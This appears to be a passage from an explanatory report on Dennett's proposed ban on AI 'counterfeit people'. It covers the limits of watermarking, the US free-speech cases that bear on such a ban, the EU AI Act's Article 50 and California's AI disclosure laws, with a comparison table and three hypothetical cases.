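Some fakes have no watermark to remove. SynthID-Text works in the program that picks each word, and anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer controls that program. Dathathri and colleagues acknowledge that watermarking is hard to enforce on such models, and that watermarking in general requires the companies and people who run models to coordinate. A law can punish a domestic company that releases an unmarked model, but it can do little about copies already on people's computers or a scam centre in a country that won't hand over its staff.

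Cindy Cohn, then head of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, raised the same problem in a 2024 podcast. She said that the people "you most want to catch", such as those running sophisticated campaigns to upset elections, would be able to remove the mark or fake it. Her colleague Jacob Hoffman-Andrews doubted that watermarks would stop even petty deception. His example was a popular kind of Facebook post, an AI image of a man beside a wooden dog he has supposedly carved with a chainsaw. People who post such images for likes already cut artists' signatures off drawings, so he expected them to remove watermarks too.

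Watermarks are even harder to check during a live conversation. A grandmother who hears a voice on the phone has no detector for it. Anthropic offers its text detector only to approved organisations such as regulators, police forces, news media and researchers, along with some businesses. Even if she had access, the detector would find only Claude's mark, because each company has its own key and perhaps its own method.

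### Who tells the viewer?

A hidden watermark warns people only if a platform or device turns it into a visible label. Some platforms, including Instagram and TikTok, label AI-made content, but Edwards cites a 2026 British parliamentary briefing which found that no major platform had begun to filter content by watermark. Platforms also have a commercial reason to keep labels discreet. Uuk quotes the researcher Walter Pasquarelli, who points to evidence that people engage much less with media once they know it is AI-generated. These labels fall far short of the interrupting warning that Dennett wanted every phone and television to give.

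The people who publish the material can't be relied on to disclose that it is AI-made either. Fortune (October 2026), in "Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads...", reported on American campaign videos collected by 11 October by the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising. Of 220 videos made at least partly with AI, more than 70 percent did not disclose it. The researchers managed to identify these videos, so the main obstacle was the lack of a label for viewers, not detection.

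Dennett's device checks would not depend on the publisher, but a phone would have to examine every message, call and video for the marks of every AI company, whereas a copier looks for one pattern in one kind of image. If the keys were on the phone, someone would eventually extract them, and anyone with a key can forge or erase marks more easily. If the phone sent each message to the companies for checking, they could read private correspondence. Cryptographic methods that check a message without revealing it might reduce these risks, but the phone would still screen everything its owner receives.

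Schliesser warns that fear of deception can make governments go too far. In trying to stop people from treating the wrong things as persons, they might create a surveillance society, which would also damage trust. The history of counterfeiting supports him. In the 1980s Xerox and Canon developed a code of tiny yellow dots to calm fears that colour copiers would be used to produce fake money. Many colour laser printers now put such dots on every page, recording the date, time and machine, which makes ordinary letters traceable. The public learned of the dots only in 2004. Watermarks need not lead to tracking, since Anthropic says that its own carries no information about the user. The greater risk comes from checking for them. Edwards fears that automated moderation will start to treat a mark, or the lack of one, as evidence that a message is deceptive or unlawful.

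### Marking people instead

Just as central banks mark genuine money, a law could let real people prove that they are human. This approach would not depend on finding watermarks in fakes, which open-weight models can leave out. Schliesser notes that people are already used to similar checks, such as passwords, two-factor verification, ID cards and passport controls. A bank that phones a customer could prove its identity in the same way, and a family can agree on a secret question.

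Proving that one is human without revealing one's name is more difficult. World, a project that OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman co-founded, scans people's irises and gives each person a credential to use online. In 2024, Spain's data protection authority ordered it to stop collecting such data there. Less intrusive methods may work, but the owner of any credential can lend it to a machine, which is a weakness that banknotes don't have. The credential shows only that a human being is behind an account, so a swindler could pass the check and still let a chatbot write all his messages. If websites began to require such credentials, people who could not get one, or who had good reason to stay anonymous, would also be treated as fakes.

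## Would free speech law allow the ban, and how do later disclosure laws compare?

A ban on imitating people would also ban some kinds of speech, but none of Dennett's main critics argued this at length. Sartwell came closest, with a joke about prosecuting Martin Amis for his characters. Schliesser also feared overreach, but his concern was surveillance. The objection is still serious in the United States, where the First Amendment protects much speech that other countries restrict.

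Courts have not settled whether the First Amendment covers chatbot output. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, hearing a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, said she was not yet prepared to hold that a companion chatbot's output was speech. If other judges agree, a ban on such chatbots would face fewer obstacles. But Dennett's proposal would also affect people who use AI to make their own videos, stories and arguments, which are plainly speech.

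### Pictures of money

Counterfeiting law has its own free speech case. In February 1981 Sports Illustrated ran a cover with a colour picture of $100 bills pouring into a basketball hoop, for a story about bribery. The Secret Service told the publisher, Time, that the cover was illegal and that it would have to seize the printing plates. Section 474 of the criminal code banned copying banknotes. Section 504 exempted pictures with an "educational, historical, or newsworthy" purpose, or one of a few others, but only if they were black and white and much larger or smaller than real notes.

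Time sued and won in part. In *Regan v. Time, Inc.* (1984), eight of the nine US Supreme Court justices rejected the purpose test, because officials would have to judge a picture's message to decide whether it was newsworthy. A majority upheld the limits on size and colour, which apply regardless of the picture's message. The size limit also ensures that the picture can't deceive "the unwary and inattentive".

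The narrow ban resembles the size limit, since it would let people say anything through an AI that nobody could mistake for a person. The broad ban resembles Section 474 without its exemptions, a version the trial court had found too broad. The Supreme Court upheld the section only in combination with the exemptions, which let publishers print images of money that can't pass for cash. The broad ban would have no such exemption for a chatbot whose label keeps it from passing for human.

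But the comparison only partly supports the narrow ban. Time had to shrink a picture and print it in black and white, but it didn't have to tell readers anything. An AI label is a statement, and American courts are suspicious of laws that make people speak.

### Lies that cheat nobody

In United States v. Alvarez (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a federal law that made it a crime to falsely claim to hold the Medal of Honor. Xavier Alvarez, a member of a California water board, had made that claim at a public meeting. The vote was six to three, but no opinion had a majority. Justice Anthony Kennedy, writing for four justices, wrote that a statement does not lose First Amendment protection merely because it is false.

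The government's argument in that case was much like Dennett's. The government said that false claims dilute the value of real medals, as forged notes dilute a currency. Kennedy agreed that the honour of the medals was important, but he saw no evidence that lies like Alvarez's had lowered the public's opinion of them, and he suggested a public database of genuine recipients instead. The first harm Dennett describes, a general loss of trust, is equally diffuse. A prosecutor defending his ban would need evidence that counterfeit people cause this loss, and would have to explain why a register of real people, or some other check, would not be enough.

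Alvarez allows the state to punish lies told to obtain money or another material advantage. Kennedy also distinguished laws against impersonating government officials. In 2013 Congress passed a new medals law that covers only people who lie to gain money, property or another tangible benefit.

### Strict liability for passing things on

Smith v. California (1959) is a serious obstacle to combining strict liability with a crime of "passing along". A Los Angeles ordinance punished booksellers for stocking an obscene book even if they didn't know what was in it. The Constitution doesn't protect obscenity, but the Supreme Court reversed a bookseller's conviction. A seller who risks jail over any unread book will stock only what he has inspected, so his customers lose lawful books too.

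Dennett's offence would be harder on the people it covers than the law in Smith was on booksellers, who could at least read the book. Someone who forwards a video can't tell a genuine recording, which never had a watermark, from a fake whose watermark somebody has removed, so the safe course would be to forward nothing. Smith is less of a problem for a rule aimed at AI companies, which know that their product is artificial. It is far from clear, though, that an engineer could go to prison for a stranger's misuse of that product.

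### California's election deepfakes

California tested part of Dennett's idea in 2024 with AB 2839, a law against deceptive AI images, video and audio about elections. Anyone who received such material could sue whoever made or reposted it. Satirists could escape liability by adding a disclaimer. Christopher Kohls, a satirist, had made a parody campaign advertisement with an AI copy of Kamala Harris's voice. He challenged the law in court, along with the satirical website The Babylon Bee and another humorist.

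In *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025), Judge John Mendez of the US District Court for the Eastern District of California permanently barred the state from enforcing its law on election deepfakes against the plaintiffs. He accepted that deepfakes threaten elections, citing the 2024 robocalls that imitated Joe Biden and urged people in New Hampshire not to vote, but he objected to how the law addressed the threat. It punished fakes that were only "reasonably likely" to do harm, let people sue even if they had not been harmed, and covered fakes that hurt a candidate but not fakes that helped one. He wrote that requiring a disclaimer for parody "would kill the joke", and in many videos the disclaimer would have filled the whole screen.

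Mendez also found the law unconstitutionally vague, partly because the state's lawyer wouldn't say whether it applied to the Harris video. Dennett's proposal could face the same objection because it doesn't define the crime of making "counterfeit people".

The ruling is a limited guide because a trial court's decision doesn't bind other judges, and this one concerned political satire, which American law protects about as strongly as any speech. Mendez also suggested narrower laws that courts might uphold, such as one against false statements about when and where to vote.

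### Compelled labels and anonymous speakers

Lamo and Calo (2019), in *Regulating Bot Speech*, argue that even a duty to say "I am a bot" can do harm, at least when it applies to every bot in every setting. They think a disclosure rule for commercial bots is reasonable, since regulators already make celebrities reveal when a company pays them to praise its product. A rule for electioneering bots could be justified as protecting the integrity of elections. But neither reason applies to an artist whose account makes readers wonder whether a person or a program is writing. The label would destroy that work, and the artist couldn't convey the same message through another channel.

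Labels can also fail to prevent the harm bots do. Lamo and Calo point out that political bots often work through sheer numbers, making a candidate look popular or flooding a discussion with abuse. A thousand labelled bots can still push a topic up a platform's list of trends. If labels do so little to reduce the danger, a court may doubt that the law's benefits justify its burden on speech.

Legislators therefore face problems with both narrow and broad rules. Courts are more suspicious of a rule limited to politics because it singles out a subject. A rule limited to satire failed in *Kohls v. Bonta*, partly because it left more harmful fakes alone. A general rule avoids singling anyone out but covers a lot of harmless speech.

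Enforcement could also threaten Americans' constitutional right to speak anonymously about politics. Lamo and Calo imagine an account that keeps replying to a local politician's followers with the same criticism of his record. The politician suspects a bot and complains to a prosecutor. If the account belongs to a human, she may have to reveal her name to prove it, which would tell the politician who his critic is. Lamo and Calo wrote in 2019 that a person might prove herself human just by holding a conversation, but Jones and Bergen's experiment shows that conversation is now much weaker proof.

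Platforms might avoid such disputes by removing suspicious accounts. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Cavalier Bot Regulation and the First Amendment’s Threat Model* warns that badly drafted labelling laws could lead to the removal of lawful human speech and silence less powerful communities. A universal label would also let a foreign government block all bots at once, including those that criticise it.

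### Which parts would survive?

The broad ban would almost certainly fail in an American court. A tutor openly labelled as AI deceives nobody, so the state couldn't treat it as fraud, and labelling is an obvious way to prevent deception without a ban.

The narrow ban would probably survive in part. The part most likely to survive is the duty on companies to build in a hidden watermark, which doesn't alter what a user is trying to say. A duty to disclose AI in sales would also have a good chance of surviving, because courts let the state require factual disclosures that prevent consumers from being misled. The ban would probably fail if applied to art, satire or anonymous political argument. Strict criminal liability for people who unknowingly pass fakes along would be very hard to defend in any setting.

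Dennett's best reply is that the First Amendment has never protected fraud. A swindler who poses as someone's grandson already risks up to 20 years in prison for wire fraud, whether he uses his own voice or a machine-generated one. The Federal Trade Commission can already act against deceptive selling. A ban limited to such cases would raise few constitutional problems.

But this reply also weakens the case for a new crime. Mendez treated the existing remedies as a point against California, because a state that can use other laws has less reason to restrict speech. Those laws mostly don't cover the general suspicion that spreads even when a fake cheats nobody in particular, which is the harm Dennett began with and, after Alvarez, the hardest to punish.

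### Harari and Marcus

Two of Dennett's allies proposed versions that avoid some of these problems. Harari presented his at a UN conference in Geneva in July 2023, as Mollman (2023) reported for Fortune in *Tech execs should face ‘20 years in jail’ for letting A.I. bots*. He would allow human-seeming bots but ban passing them off in public as human. He said an AI doctor could be very helpful, provided that patients know it isn't human. He suggested 20 years in prison for faking people, and the same for allowing fake people on a platform "without taking effective countermeasures".

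This is close to the narrow ban, but it treats platforms more fairly than strict liability would, because a company that made a real effort would not be liable. It would probably have to be a federal law. Bloomberg Government's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge* (2025) describes AB 2655, a California law that would have made platforms remove deepfakes of candidates close to an election when users reported them. Mendez struck it down too, because it conflicted with Section 230, the federal law that shields platforms from liability for most of what users post, according to the Daily Journal's *Federal judge strikes down California deepfake law* (2025). Section 230 doesn't block federal criminal law, so it wouldn't prevent Congress from passing a criminal ban, although the free speech problem would remain.

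In *We URGENTLY need a federal law forbidding AI from impersonating humans* (2026), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues that Dennett was right and that cheap deepfakes have made the matter urgent. He wants Congress to forbid anyone to present machine output as human. He would also ban deepfakes of living people made without their consent, except for "obvious parody", and stop chatbots from using the first person.

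The exception makes his law easier to defend than Dennett's. The first-person rule goes further than the narrow ban, because it would apply even to a chatbot that everyone knows is a machine. The rule at least addresses Dennett's worry that people can't help treating a fluent machine as a person, but it would be hard to draft. Someone who asks a chatbot for a cover letter needs it to write "I", and a legislature would have to justify letting a novelist's robot say "I" while forbidding a company's robot to do so.

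### Article 50 of the EU AI Act

The European Union chose a disclosure rule. Article 50 of its AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026, and it leaves human-seeming AI legal. Its main duties are these:

- A company that provides an AI system for talking to people must design it so that they learn they are dealing with an AI, unless this would be obvious to a reasonably observant person.
- A company whose system generates text, images, audio or video must mark the output in a way that software can detect. Systems already on the market before August had until 2 December 2026 to comply.
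- Anyone who uses AI professionally to make a deepfake must disclose that the content is artificial. The Act defines a deepfake as an image, recording or video that resembles existing people, places or events and would falsely appear authentic.
- Anyone who professionally publishes AI-written text to inform the public about matters of public interest must say so, unless a human has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility.

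The duty is lighter for a deepfake in an evidently artistic, satirical or fictional work, because its maker need only disclose it in a way that doesn't spoil the work. This addresses Mendez's complaint about the size of California's disclaimer, but not his view that the state shouldn't make a satirist explain the joke at all.

The marking duty doesn't cover AI that only helps with routine editing, and some police systems are exempt from disclosure. Private individuals acting outside their work don't have to label deepfakes. But Article 50 doesn't exempt open-source systems.

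A company that breaks these rules risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (or, for small firms, whichever is lower). Regulators needn't prove intent, though they consider it when setting the fine. A voluntary code published in June 2026 describes how companies can meet the marking and labelling duties.

### California's disclosure laws

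California's bot law, SB 1001, took effect in 2019. The original bill would have made it illegal to use any bot online with intent to mislead someone about its artificial identity, which is nearly the narrow ban. The EFF objected on free speech grounds, and legislators cut the bill back to bots used to sell something or influence a vote. The user must also intend to deceive people about the content of the message, and a clear disclosure removes liability. *I Smell a Bot*, an article in the Houston Law Review, recommends widening the commercial part so that the law wouldn't have to single out politics.

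California's AI Transparency Act, SB 942, has applied since August 2026, after legislators postponed it. It covers AI systems with more than a million monthly users. Their makers must put a hidden disclosure in images, video and audio, offer users a visible one, and provide a free detection tool. The Act doesn't cover text, including written chat. From 2027, amendments passed in 2025 require large platforms to show users the provenance data they find. From 2028, makers of cameras and phones must let people mark their own recordings as genuine, much as central banks mark real money.

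| Rule | Who it binds | What it forbids | Intent needed | Penalty | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dennett's ban | AI companies, their executives and technicians, and people who pass fakes along | Making or passing along counterfeit people (under the narrow ban, only unmarked ones), and disabling watermarks | None, if strict liability applies throughout | Up to life in prison, plus restitution | None stated |
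| Harari's version | People who fake humans, and platforms | Passing a bot off as a person, or letting fake people onto a platform without effective countermeasures | Not specified | 20 years in prison | Openly artificial bots |
| Article 50 | AI providers and professional users | Failing to disclose an AI, mark its output, or label deepfakes and some public-interest text | None, but it affects the fine | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover | Obvious AI, routine editing, human-reviewed text, some police uses; lighter duty for art and satire |
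| California's bot law | People who use bots online | Hiding that a bot is a bot in order to sell or to influence a vote | Intent to mislead about identity and to deceive about content | None of its own; up to $2,500 per violation under unfair competition law | Bots that disclose |
| California's AI Transparency Act | Makers of large AI systems; platforms and device makers later | Leaving out hidden marks or the detection tool | None | $5,000 per violation, for each day | Text; games, films and television that users don't generate |

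### Three cases

Suppose an app offers lonely adults an AI friend and tells them clearly at the start that it is an AI. The broad ban would make this a serious crime. The narrow ban and Harari's version would allow it, as does Article 50 if the output also carries a machine-readable mark. California's bot law doesn't forbid it either. A newer Californian law on companion chatbots, in force since January 2026, requires a notice whenever a reasonable user might think the companion was human. If the company knows a user is a child, it must repeat the notice at least every three hours.

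Users may trust a machine too much even when it is labelled, and disclosure requirements mostly leave that danger to other rules. The AI Act, for instance, separately bans manipulative techniques that distort people's behaviour and cause significant harm, whether or not the system is labelled.

Suppose an AI with a convincing voice phones people to sell insurance and never mentions that it is a machine. Dennett and Harari would both treat this as a crime. Article 50 requires the company that built the system to make it disclose that it is an AI. Article 50 less clearly covers a seller who switches the disclosure off, although European consumer law may. California's bot law probably does not cover the call, because it applies to websites and apps, and because the seller may be telling the truth about the insurance. Federal law covers much of what California's law leaves out. In February 2024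 the Federal Communications Commission ruled that AI voices count as "artificial" under a 1991 law on telephone calls, so a seller needs written consent before using one. People who receive such calls without consenting can sue for $500 each, or up to $1,500 if the violation was wilful. Free speech law is the smallest obstacle to Dennett's aim in this case, and the penalties he proposes are hardly needed.

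The third case is Kohls's video of Harris. The broad ban would make it a crime, and the narrow ban would allow it only with a watermark. Harari didn't say how he would treat satire. Marcus would exempt obvious parody, but California argued in court that a voter could have mistaken this video for a real one, so his exception might not cover any convincing imitation. Article 50 would require a discreet label if Kohls made the video professionally. California tried to require a large label but lost in court. The state's AI Transparency Act would instead require a large AI company to put a hidden mark in any video or audio its system generated for Kohls, who wouldn't have to disclose anything himself.
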